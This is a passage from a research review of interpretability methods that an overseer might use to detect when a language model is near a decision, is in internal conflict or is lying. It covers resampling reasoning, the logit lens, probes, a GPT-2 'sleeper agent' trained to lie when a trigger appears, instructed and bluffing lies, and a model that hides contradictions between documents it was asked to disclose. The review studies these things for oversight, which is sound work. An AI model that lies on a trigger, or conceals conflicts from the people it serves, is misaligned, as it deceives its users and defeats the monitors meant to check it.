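Small risks also add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of being replaced by one that changes the likely outcome, an answer of 150 tokens has only a 22% chance of avoiding every such replacement. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the average chance of avoiding them at 13% to 33%, depending on the task.

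### Doing it with fewer samples

The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, so it covered only 30 questions per task. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) looked for a method that needed less compute and examined how much of the variation along a text was real. They used two models with 8 billion parameters and 100 exam questions, with 200 continuations per candidate token as the reference. On one question, they collected 1,000 continuations per token, and the outcome curve became smooth except at forking points. The error shrank with the square root of the sample size, as pure sampling error would. Most of the variation in a 30-sample curve is therefore sampling noise rather than sensitivity to every word.

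Their method uses this smoothness to reduce the number of samples needed. It first estimates where the change points are, then averages neighbouring positions that have no change point between them, using held-out samples to choose how much to smooth. When the researchers resampled at every token, 5 smoothed samples were about as accurate as 110 raw ones (a 22-fold gain), and 30 were as accurate as about 220 (a 7-fold gain). When they resampled at every fourth token, the gains fell to 5-fold and 3-fold.

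The savings disappear at the largest forks, where the outcome distribution moved by more than 0.2 between neighbouring positions. Smoothing was slightly worse there than using the raw counts. An overseer would care most about these forks, though they are also the easiest to see without smoothing. Skipping too many tokens is riskier. Near forks, the average error rose from 0.067 to 0.159 when the spacing grew from 4 tokens to 16, because the wider spacing effectively missed the fork.

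### Where reasoning models settle on refusing

*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* applied a simpler, sentence-by-sentence version to harmful and borderline requests. It first sampled five chains of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts, then five final replies from each chain. In all four models, replies to the same prompt varied much less once the reasoning was fixed, so much of the uncertainty about refusing was resolved before the visible reply began.

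To find when each model settled on a choice, the researchers restarted it after each sentence of its reasoning, generated ten completions from each point, and scored them for compliance from 0 to 1. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on a larger model's reasoning, the scores often stopped varying after the first sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, they converged more gradually.

One prompt was a request for instructions on identity theft. When the smaller model's reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might commit identity theft", 15 completions had an average compliance score of 0.98. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to commit identity theft", the average was 0.00. In another model trained on the same larger model's reasoning, the same openings gave averages of 1.00 and 0.13. Both openings describe the task accurately, but the first presents it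 as the model's own project and the second as a stranger's request, which may explain the difference.

Some openings left the outcome unsettled. A sentence about trying to "educate someone" on the crime scored 0.18 on average in the first model and 0.58 in the second, with a wide spread in both.

The researchers chose prompts on which the scores varied a lot between pieces of reasoning but hardly at all within one, so these results don't show that early commitment is normal. Their cut-off was a standard deviation of 0.43, which would mean that the model complied between about 25% and 75% of the time if every reply scored either 0 or 1. In effect, they picked near-ties that the reasoning resolved. This makes the finding more useful to an overseer, because resampling only the first sentence would reveal much of the instability on such prompts in the smaller model.

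An overseer can also keep the reasoning and change the prompt. Suppose a prompt gives the model a reason to exaggerate an estimate. The overseer could cut the reasoning off partway, place the same text under a prompt with the opposite incentive, and sample continuations under both prompts. If the results match, the incentive in the prompt no longer affects the answer. The answer may still be biased, though, because the original incentive may have influenced the reasoning written so far.

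### A forced answer and an eventual answer

Sampling continuations takes a lot of compute, so many researchers cut the reasoning short and make the model answer immediately. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) did this after every sentence for three models on maths, logic and science questions. Confidence tended to jump at a single sentence, which the paper calls the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 13% to 23% of the way through the reasoning in a Gemma model, and 43% to 68% in GPT-OSS-20B.

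They conclude that the text after the boundary has little or no effect on the answer, but one of their own tests suggests this is too strong. When they altered half the numbers after the boundary, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs. They also studied only cases in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 0.5.

Without forcing an answer, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, calculated the log-odds at each token of the model continuing with a "yes" rather than a "no" verdict. They defined the commitment time as the first token at which the eventual answer led by at least 2 and never fell behind again before the answer appeared. In simple arithmetic tasks, Qwen3-4B reached this point an average of 17 to 31 tokens before its answer was visible. The measure tracked the model's eventual answer even when that answer was wrong. But confirming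 that the lead never reversed requires the whole text, so a live monitor can't use the measure as defined. Zhang and colleagues also note that restarting greedy decoding partway along a greedy path proves nothing, since it always reproduces the same ending.

Models don't always commit to an answer early. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that in written-out arithmetic, models could often give the correct answer early but then lost it, and settled on a stable answer near the end.

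A forced answer can also differ sharply from the answer the model would reach after more reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 90 points at which a small reasoning model already had the right answer to a maths problem, and inserted a sentence claiming that a wrong answer was correct. The model was then right only 32% of the time when it had to answer immediately, but 94% of the time when it carried on reasoning, almost the same as without the misleading sentence. A monitor that relied on forced answers would have reported a reversal that users would rarely see.

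Zhou and colleagues also explain why an outcome curve that wanders up and down is not evidence of accumulation. The probability of the eventual outcome is a martingale, which means that its expected next value is always its current value. In the earlier example, the probability of refusal is 0.66, and the first word moves it to 0.9 with probability 0.7 or to 0.1 with probability 0.3. The average of those is still 0.66. Any process that reveals a random result bit by bit behaves like this, including turning over a shuffled deck one card at a time. (The curve can drift along a greedy path, which always takes the likelier word.)

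### The logit lens

Within a single token, the usual tool is the logit lens, a method that converts an intermediate layer's state into token scores with the model's own output matrix. For the state *h*(ℓ) after layer ℓ, it gives

*p*(ℓ) = softmax( *W* · norm(*h*(ℓ)) )

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies after its last layer, and *W* is the matrix that turns the result into one logit per token. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual probabilities. At an earlier layer, it gives the probabilities that would result if the remaining layers added nothing, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*.

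The margin between two answers therefore has a value at every layer. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final margin is, apart from the rescaling, the sum of the layers' contributions. This resembles a running total, but the contributions aren't repeated noisy samples of the same evidence, and the process doesn't stop when the margin reaches a threshold.

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used these margins to look for competition between answers. They tested 18 language models, from 124 million to 405 billion parameters, on questions with a correct answer and a wrong one. In some questions the wrong answer was tempting. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, for example, but Chicago is much larger. Their margin Δ is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, and *m* is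 its lowest value in any layer. They defined two measures:

- **Change of mind** is 0 if *m* is never negative. Otherwise it is min(0, final Δ) − *m*. If the correct answer wins, this equals the largest lead that the wrong answer ever had. If the wrong answer wins, it is the amount by which that lead had shrunk by the end.
- **Time to decision** is the layer from which the correct answer stays level or ahead until the end. If it never does, the score is the number of layers.

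Four invented examples with five layers each show how these measures relate to a near-tie:

| Margin after each layer | Change of mind | Time to decision | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| −1, −3, −1, 2, 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| −1, −3, −2, −1, 0.2 | 3 | 5 | 0.2 |

The second decision reverses partway through and still ends with a wide margin, while the third ends as a near-tie without ever reversing. Neither measure can replace the final margin, but both add information about whether a competing answer was ahead earlier.

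### What 18 models showed

Both measures from Hu and colleagues were generally higher when the wrong answer was tempting. On the questions about capitals, the 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 favoured the tempting city in its middle layers and the correct one in later layers. Throughout their layers, GPT-2, the smallest model, favoured the tempting city and Llama-3.1 405B, the largest, favoured the correct one.

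In two tasks that required reasoning, however, Hu and colleagues found no clear increase in change of mind on the conflicting items, although time to decision was still generally higher. In one task, models had to use a clue about a person's gender that went against the stereotype for the person's job. In the other, they had to judge whether an argument was valid when its conclusion clashed with common beliefs.

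Mid-sized models had the highest change-of-mind scores, whether or not the wrong answer was tempting, so a high score doesn't always indicate a specific conflict. The largest models settled earliest, and tempting answers delayed them less. The strongest current models may therefore show little internal competition on questions this easy, and an overseer would need harder questions to detect that competition.

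The best evidence that layers resemble time comes from comparing models with people. Hu and colleagues had participants type or choose the capitals, and also used existing data on response times and mouse movements. Adding measures of how the scores changed across layers often predicted human accuracy and effort better than the final scores alone, although many combinations of model and measure predicted almost nothing. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) similarly links the depth at which a model resolves a word to the time people spend reading it. These results show only that some inputs are hard for both people and models, not that an answer that settled late was close to losing.

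*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies a problem closer to an overseer's. The researchers told a 28-layer model not to use a particular word, then tracked that word's probability through the layers. The probability stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and rose in the last six. It typically peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model obeyed, but it kept rising when the model disobeyed. The curves had to end in different places because the researchers grouped them by outcome, but they could have separated at any layer. The late peak suggests that a forbidden option can gain support internally and then lose it before the output.

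### The hard decision layer

Another study found a much more abrupt pattern. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four models multiple-choice questions and used the logit lens to rank the answer letters after every layer. They defined the hard decision layer as the one where the average rank of the eventual choice improves most. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the results were:

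| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy at it | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

Every sequence of layers has a steepest step, so finding one is not evidence of an abrupt change unless the step is large. In Qwen, it accounted for the whole improvement, which looks more like abrupt commitment than gradual accumulation. In the other three models, it accounted for only part of the improvement, and later layers added a further 8 to 17 percentage points.

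In Qwen, the step came at layer 25 on all four sets of questions, and fine-tuning didn't move it. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 0.24 to 0.40, but its eventual choice still went from an average rank of 2.22 to 1.05 at that layer. Qwen settled on wrong answers as early as on right ones, whereas an evidence accumulator would normally take longer on harder questions.

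Layer 25 might therefore be where the model translates a choice it has already made into a letter. The researchers tracked only the labels A to D and acknowledge that earlier layers could represent the same option in another form, such as "second". Results with other labels support this explanation. With roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy on a set of science questions rose from 0.27 to 0.57 at layer 25 and only later reached 0.77. With ordinary numbers, it rose from 0.31 to 0.73 at the same layer and finished at 0.75. The step was also less distinct when Qwen wrote out solutions to maths problems.

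Other evidence on whether hard decisions take more layers is mixed. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, compared right and wrong answers in five models and found that confidence rose abruptly at similar layers for both. Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later, but the correlations were mostly weak, ranging from −0.17 to 0.48. The comparison is also an indirect test of near-ties, since a model can strongly favor a wrong answer. Sorting the questions by final margin would have been more direct.

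*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) controlled difficulty more carefully, using puzzles about family relationships that needed between 2 and 10 steps. In several of the larger models, the correct answer began to emerge a few layers earlier on the easier puzzles, but most smaller models showed no such difference. In almost all the models, the last few layers also spread probability back out to other tokens, so a near-tie in the final layer could follow a clear lead a few layers earlier.

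### What averaging can create

Some of these patterns could come from averaging results across questions. Abrupt switches at different layers on different questions would average out to a smooth ramp, as with the brain signal that Hajimohammadi and colleagues recorded.

Averaging can't easily explain an abrupt step like Qwen's. On CommonsenseQA, the average rank of Qwen's eventual choice went from 2.42 to 1.01 in one layer. With 100 questions, an average of 1.01 means the eventual choice already ranked first on at least 99 of them.

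Ranks hide the size of each lead, however. A margin that climbs steadily from −0.2 to 0.2 changes the ranking abruptly when it passes zero. Probabilities can also make a steady change look abrupt. If a margin rises through −6, −2, 2 and 6 in equal steps, the probabilities are 0.002, 0.119, 0.881 and 0.998, so the middle step looks 6.5 times as large as the others. This also affects studies of written reasoning, including the jumps in confidence that Scalena and colleagues report. Plotting the margin for individual prompts would avoid both problems.

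Averaging over text has a further trap, because some answers finish before others. Zhou and colleagues tracked the accuracy of one small model's unfinished reasoning on maths problems and found that it fell by 8.3 percentage points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The reasoning that was still running had actually improved by 8.5 points. The average fell because the easier problems finished early, which removed 16.8 points' worth of mostly correct answers. (Layers don't have this problem, since every token goes through all of them.)

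### What the lens can create

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores information in the format that the output matrix takes as input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, warns that this is often false. Belrose and colleagues found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B, on average over many texts, the lens favoured some tokens and neglected others compared with the model's real output, by around 4 to 5 bits in most layers. On the same measure, the outputs of a 160-million-parameter model and a 12-billion-parameter model from the same family differed by 0.0068 bits.

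The paper concludes that the lens's changing predictions can't be interpreted as beliefs updating on evidence. The lens's bias disappears by the last layer, so an observer could predict which way its predictions will move, which wouldn't be possible with a rational agent's beliefs.

Such a bias could produce a false change of mind. Suppose the model's true margin for Springfield over Chicago is 1 in every layer, but the lens shifts it 2 points towards Chicago in the middle layers. The measured margin is then −1 in the middle layers and 1 at the end, which gives a change-of-mind score of 1 even though the true margin never changed.

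This is a concern for Hu and colleagues' capitals task. In the conflicting items, the wrong answer was always the largest city, whose name is probably more common in text than the capital's. In their example without conflict, Paris against Marseilles, the correct answer is the larger city. A lens biased towards common names would raise the change-of-mind score in exactly the items where they expected conflict. The bias should largely cancel out in the gender and argument tasks, where the same answer words appear with and without conflict. The effect on change of mind disappeared in those tasks.

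There is also evidence against this explanation. The effect did appear for animal categories, such as whether a whale is a mammal or a fish, where the answer words overlap between conditions too (though only six of those items involved conflict). Hu and colleagues also got similar results with the tuned lens, a method that Belrose and colleagues designed to reduce the bias. It adjusts each layer's state before decoding it:

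TunedLens(*h*(ℓ)) = LogitLens(*A*(ℓ) *h*(ℓ) + *b*(ℓ))

Training sets the matrix *A* and vector *b* for each layer so that the decoded probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This reduces the bias considerably, but because the tuned lens is trained to predict the final output, it may output an answer that is not yet readable in the state and will emerge only after more processing. Curth and colleagues chose the ordinary lens for this reason.

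The ordinary lens is therefore likely to detect an answer late, and the tuned lens may detect it early. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also describes the ordinary lens as a conservative estimator of commitment. Running both gives a rough range for when an answer became available. When a probe trained to find an answer in a layer's state finds one, it is also unclear whether the model has settled on it.

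A margin near zero in an early layer is particularly weak evidence of conflict under either lens, because the model may not have computed anything about the two options yet. Checking their combined probability helps, as it does at the output. In the forbidden-word experiment, the forbidden word had almost no probability through layer 21, so an apparent tie at layer 10 between it and another unlikely word would not have been evidence of conflict.

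A stronger test is to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* removed the part of the state that pointed towards the answer token, at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter model, this changed whether the answer was correct in up to 55% of cases on one logic task, with the largest effect in the late layers. To find near-ties this way, researchers would have to vary the size of the change and record the smallest one that flips the answer.

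## Training and checking a probe for internal conflict

The logit lens shows only which next token a state would make most likely. Researchers can train a probe to look for any property they can label, including conflict. But a probe learns whatever separates the labelled groups, which may be the topic, the length of the prompt or the wording of an instruction. Fitting a probe is quick, and most of the work goes into ruling out these other explanations.

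### The procedure

A careful study has seven steps:

1. Choose a label, such as whether the inputs contradict each other, how often the outcome flips under resampling, or whether the model is lying about something it knows.
2. Choose which token position and layer to read, without looking at the test data.
3. Split the data by question, so that no question supplies both training and test examples.
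4. Fit a linear probe.
5. Compare it with cheap baselines, such as the entropy of the model's output or a classifier that reads only the words of the prompt.
6. Test it on a format that was absent from training.
7. Change the internal state along the direction that the probe reads, and see whether the behaviour changes.

For a state *h*, the probe in the fourth step is usually a logistic regression:

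P(label) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

Training sets the weights *w* and the offset *b*. A simpler method uses the difference between the two groups' average states as the direction.

A score of zero marks the boundary between the two training groups, so a probe that separates refusals from compliance could give a score of zero when both tendencies are strong or when both are weak. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a separate probe for each tendency, and examples without that tendency to compare against.

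The split matters because a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels on a few hundred examples. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained four probes of increasing size to predict a model's final answer from its state before any reasoning. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 96%, but accuracy on new questions stayed between 16% and 19%, about chance.

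Small mistakes in the test setup can also inflate a probe's results. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) reports two that affected earlier versions of the work. First, a random split put examples from the same source question in both the training and test sets. Second, a probe that compared two answers had learned to prefer whichever came first, and the better answer always came first during testing. Kirin fixed the second problem by scoring only the difference between the two answers' states, with no offset, so that swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score.

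Probing the last token before the reply, a natural place to look for a decision, can give misleading results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) found that states at this token vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions in four models. Unrelated directions overlap a lot in so few dimensions. In one model, directions known to carry moral content had overlap scores of 0.40 to 0.47 with one another, while random directions could reach 0.56. A low overlap score at this token is therefore not evidence that the model lacks the information.

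### How the label decides what the probe detects

A probe trained on the label "the inputs contradict each other" learns to detect contradictory inputs, whether or not the model came close to choosing either side. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call such a contradiction objective conflict and distinguish it from effective conflict, which influences a particular step of the model's reasoning. They gave three models prompts containing a contradiction, for example between an image and its accompanying text, and found effective conflict in 78% to 90% of the outputs. In the rest, the contradiction left no sign in the reasoning.

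A language model found those signs by marking passages in the written reasoning, so a probe trained on the marks may partly detect how the text discusses a contradiction. The probe was also fairly inaccurate on single tokens. It missed 47% of the tokens inside the marked passages and flagged 11% of the tokens outside them.

The flip rate from resampling is the label closest to a near-tie. Huang and colleagues trained ProbGuard on a similar label, the share of unsafe continuations. But a flip rate doesn't show whether the competing options were both strong or both weak.

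Knowingly lying is also different from a near-tie. A model told to lie may do so on every run, so its answer can contradict the information it has without being close to changing.

### Conflict between a passage and the model's memory

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) looked for conflict between the answers Llama3-8B had learned in training and the passages in its prompt. They first asked each question without a passage to get the model's learned answer. They then added a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer, and trained probes to tell the two cases apart from the model's state at the last token of the prompt. The probes did no better than chance in the early layers. Their accuracy began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% in layers 13 and 14.

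Another set of probes used only the contradictory passages and predicted which source the model would follow. These improved until layer 16. Zhao and colleagues infer that the model decides which source to use after it detects the conflict.

That order is plausible, but two layers is a small gap, and the peaks come from probes trained on different examples with different labels. A signal can also be present in another form before the layer where it is easiest to read. The conflict probe may also have detected odd wording rather than a clash with the model's memory. Its dataset, NQSwap, creates contradictions by replacing the correct name in a passage with another, which may make the passage read oddly. Researchers could test this by running the probe on edited passages about subjects the model knows nothing about.

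A follow-up paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), found a similar rise towards the middle layers in Llama2-7B and Gemma2-9B. It then used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal state into many features, only a few of them active at once. Editing the features most closely related to the choice of source made the models rely more on the passage or more on memory, about 10% more accurately than earlier editing methods. In Llama3-8B the edits covered layers 13 to 16, roughly where both signals had peaked.

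This is good evidence that the middle layers influence which source the model uses. It is weaker evidence about the conflict signal, because the researchers picked the features according to which source the model had used.

### Choosing a source without mentioning the conflict

Two documents in a prompt can also contradict each other. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the release of the first Pokémon game. They averaged the layer-13 states over each answer's tokens, then computed a direction by subtracting the Document 1 average from the Document 2 average. On held-out questions, this direction identified which document the answer came from with an AUROC of 0.994. When they swapped the order of the documents, the score tracked the answer's source rather than its position.

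The direction also affected which document the model used. Across 200 prompts, the model normally used Document 2 in 51.5% of cases. Adding the direction to its internal state raised that share to 74.7%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 32.2%. A random direction of the same size barely changed the share. The effect was much weaker in a second model, Gemma 3 1B, where steering flipped 28 of 960 answers and a random direction flipped 2.

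The model told the user about the contradiction in only 35% of 1,500 answers, even though the prompt asked it to point out any disagreement. The best signal for predicting whether it would do so came from layer 17, just before the reply began, and was considerably weaker, with an AUROC of 0.767. Assefa and Cho steered the model towards disclosure on 109 prompts where it had failed to mention the conflict. It then mentioned the conflict in 29 cases, or 46 when they also steered it away from picking a side.

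An overseer could use both signals to find answers in which the model clearly relied on one document and didn't mention the other. These answers aren't necessarily near-ties. The source-choice score might move toward zero as the decision gets closer, but Assefa and Cho generated their answers at temperature 0, so we can't tell from their results whether answers with scores near zero would change more often under resampling.

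### Removing a conflict-related feature group

The Stroop task, Botvinick and colleagues' favourite example of conflict, also works on models that process images. Hu (2025), *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models on images that each contained two colour words printed in coloured ink. The models had to name the two ink colours. People handle a word that conflicts with its ink colour better if the previous word did too. Twelve of the models showed the same pattern in the probability they gave to the second ink colour.

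Hu then looked inside one of them, InternVL 3.5 4B, for features that were more active on a conflicting second word when the first word had conflicted too. One such group was in layers 24 and 25. Removing it had little effect when the second word matched its ink, but raised errors sharply when it didn't:

| First word | Errors on a conflicting second word, before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
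| Matched its ink | 17.5% | 59.2% |
| Conflicted with its ink | 2.5% | 20.8% |

The features were more active in the condition with fewer errors, so they may help the model handle conflict rather than represent it. The lack of harm on matching words is also weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that could no longer name ink colours at all would still get those words right by reading them.

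Removing the features probably also caused some more general damage. Afterwards, the model sometimes answered "ink" instead of naming a colour, which it had never done before. The features were also active in many unrelated contexts, and Hu extracted them with a tool built for the underlying language model before developers adapted that model to images. The experiment shows that these features are necessary for the model to name the colour instead of reading the word, but showing that they are specific to conflict would require a comparison with other, equally active features.

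### Rift and the naive liar

In *Rift* (June 2026), Nyoma asks whether a model that lies about something it knows is in a different internal state from a model that is wrong by mistake. Comparing lies with honest answers can't settle this, because the lies are also wrong, and any difference could come from that alone.

To address this, Nyoma trained two versions of GPT-2, an old and very small language model. One version, the "sleeper agent", answered factual questions correctly unless the prompt contained a trigger, in which case it gave a particular wrong answer. The other, the "naive liar", was trained only on the wrong answers. Both could produce the same false statement, but only the sleeper agent had been trained on the correct answers too.

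To compare their internal states, Nyoma stacked the vectors for all the tokens in a text into a matrix, one matrix per layer, and calculated its singular values σ. These measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions, from the largest to the smallest. Residual rank is the share that remains after the top eight:

Residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ₈) / (sum of all σ)

If the top eight add up to 90 and the rest to 10, the residual rank is 0.1. A higher value means that the states spread over more directions, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of more competing structure. Averaged over the layers, the results were:

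| Model | Sleeper agent, honest | Sleeper agent, lying | Naive liar | Lying sleeper ÷ naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 2.29 |

The naive liar looked almost the same as the honest model, so being wrong doesn't by itself raise the residual rank.

Nyoma next took pairs of answers to the same question, one honest and one a lie, and guessed that the answer with the higher residual rank was the lie. This was right for all 25 pairs in each GPT-2 model. It was also right for every pair from three ordinary chat models told to give false answers in a roleplay (18 pairs for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 40 for Qwen2.5-7B and 34 for Phi-3-mini). The lies had 1.4 to 2.6 times the residual rank of the honest answers.

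In another test, two of the chat models made up their own lies to win a bluffing game. The method identified all 24 lies from one and all 11 from the other. Telling the models to hide the deception didn't make the lies harder to separate from truthful answers.

### What else could explain the Rift results

These samples are small, but random guessing would get 18 out of 18 pairs right only about once in 260,000 attempts. A more serious concern is that the two members of each pair may have differed in other ways that could explain the results.

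Prompt length could explain some of the ratio of 2.1 to 2.3. A text of *L* tokens has at most *L* non-zero singular values, so its residual rank is zero for up to eight tokens and tends to grow as the text gets longer. The GPT-2 prompts were short questions, and the trigger made the lying prompts longer than the naive liar's. Nyoma could check whether length matters by training the sleeper agent on another trigger that leaves its answers correct.

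The naive liar may not have been completely naive either, because it started as an ordinary GPT-2, which had probably learned some of the facts before its training on wrong answers.

Nyoma controlled for length in one chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, by padding the honest prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens. This raised their residual rank from 0.160 to 0.179, compared with 0.238 for the lies, and the lie still scored higher in all 20 pairs. But repeated filler probably adds fewer new directions than a varied instruction of equal length. A roleplay that asks for the truth would be a fairer control. The bluffing game comes close, since its honest version asks the model to help a teammate and is nearly as long, but still only one of the two prompts contains an instruction to deceive.

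The roleplay template causes a similar problem for another of the paper's results. A linear probe trained on lies about geography identified lies about science and history perfectly, but all of the lies used one template and the honest prompts were plain questions. As Nyoma acknowledges, the probe could have succeeded by recognising the template. When the training and test lies came from different templates and different model families, the average AUROC was 0.821, well above chance, so part of the signal carries over to a new format. It is less clear how much of the signal remains when prompt lengths are matched, because the score for one transfer between families then fell from 0.96 to almost 0.

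Residual rank can also reflect uncertainty. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the smallest chat model, made-up answers to questions it couldn't answer had an average residual rank of 0.208, compared with 0.176 for honest answers. Residual rank separated lies from these made-up answers better in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and perfectly in Phi-3-mini. Comparing a lie with an honest answer to the same question avoids this problem, but an overseer usually has only one answer.

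Adding the lie direction to eight honest answers never produced a plausible lie, and subtracting it from eight lies never restored the correct answer. Nyoma at first counted all eight additions as successes because the correct word had disappeared, but the outputs were nonsense, such as "Harmony" for the planet Mercury.

Rift is a promising result about instructed lies in models of up to 7 billion parameters, and other researchers should copy its naive-liar control. It is less convincing as a detector of conflict, because residual rank measures how widely the states spread and doesn't identify any two competing answers.

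### The next answer mentioned and the final answer

A probe can also predict an answer simply because the model is about to write it. A model often names several candidates while reasoning, and its internal state just before each name must contain the information needed to write it. If that name is also the final answer, the probe will seem to have detected a decision even if the model has not yet made one.

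Han and colleagues separated these possibilities in November 2026 with a synthetic reasoning task. They read the state just before a model first named a wrong candidate, at a point where it hadn't yet named the right one. At the same position, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer:

| Model | Accuracy for the next candidate (chance) | Accuracy for the final answer (chance) |
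|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 97% (23%) | 22% (19%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87% (24%) | 24% (19%) |

The probes could have been too weak to find the final answer, so Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for that answer to the states. At a tenth of its full strength, the signal raised the Qwen probe's accuracy to 32%. The probes would therefore have detected a signal of that size and form, but the model might represent its final answer in some other way.

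The pattern reversed in another experiment, where Qwen3-8B reasoned at length about exam questions and the probe could use all the states up to the current position. The probe beat its baseline by 63 percentage points when predicting the final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. It already beat the baseline for the final answer by 40 points before the reasoning had mentioned any option. The model, task, positions and type of probe all differed from the first experiment. An attempt to vary them separately failed because some of the probes didn't train properly, so it isn't known which difference caused the reversal.

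The intervention results are also inconclusive. When Han and colleagues checked their steering method, it changed the answer in none of 400 cases, so they drew no causal conclusion from it. They also replaced the state before one candidate's name with the state before another's. This changed the next name in 70% of cases and the final answer in 0.5%, but the test was exploratory and had no agreed threshold for a meaningful effect.

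Training a second probe on the next answer mentioned is an easy precaution. It would be useful for the source-choice direction in Qwen 0.8B because Assefa and Cho read that direction from the tokens of the answer itself. Their steering results suggest that the direction does more than record the words being written, but those words could still account for part of its AUROC of 0.994.

### Comparing a probe with entropy

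Researchers often compare probes with weak baselines, such as random directions or a classifier that uses only the words in the prompt. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It studies cases where an irrelevant detail changes a model's confidence in the correct answer, a phenomenon related to near-ties.

They wrote groups of four physics problems that were identical apart from one such detail. In one group, the model has to calculate an object's kinetic energy, and the prompt also gives the floor area of the laboratory, which varies from 10 to 80 square metres. They counted a group as sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other. Half of the 140 groups were sensitive for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

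A probe on the model's layer-18 state, read before the model began to answer, predicted which groups were sensitive with an AUROC of 0.760. A classifier based on the words of the prompt scored 0.651, and one that used only the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities scored 0.727. Mishra and colleagues drew 10,000 random resamples of the groups and scored both the probe and the entropy classifier on each one. The difference of 0.033 between them had a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the two methods were statistically indistinguishable.

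The probe could still have a small advantage that 135 groups are too few to detect. Its score is also somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of 28 layers. Another probe, trained to predict whether the model would answer correctly, reached 0.766, so some of the signal may just reflect difficulty.

Keeping each group on one side of the split wasn't a complete safeguard, because 71% of the held-out groups had templates similar to a training group's. When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics instead, the AUROC was 0.750, which was indistinguishable from the results with shuffled labels (*p* = 0.37). There is therefore only weak evidence that the probe works on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

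### Telling apart two runs of the same task

Task difficulty can inflate a probe's score even when the data are split correctly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each. It succeeded on nine attempts at the first task and one at the second. A predictor could ignore what happens during the runs and give every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9.

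Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task and their scores tie, so each pair counts as half. The predictor ranks the remaining pair incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100, or 0.90, even though the predictor gives every attempt at a given task the same score and so can't distinguish the failures from the successes within it.

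In general, if *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task:

Overall AUROC = *w* × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − *w*) × (AUROC between tasks)

In one collection of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, *w* was about 0.0007, so improving a predictor from guessing to perfection within tasks would raise its overall AUROC by less than 0.0004. If a study has only one run per task, *w* is zero, and the overall AUROC does not measure within-task performance.

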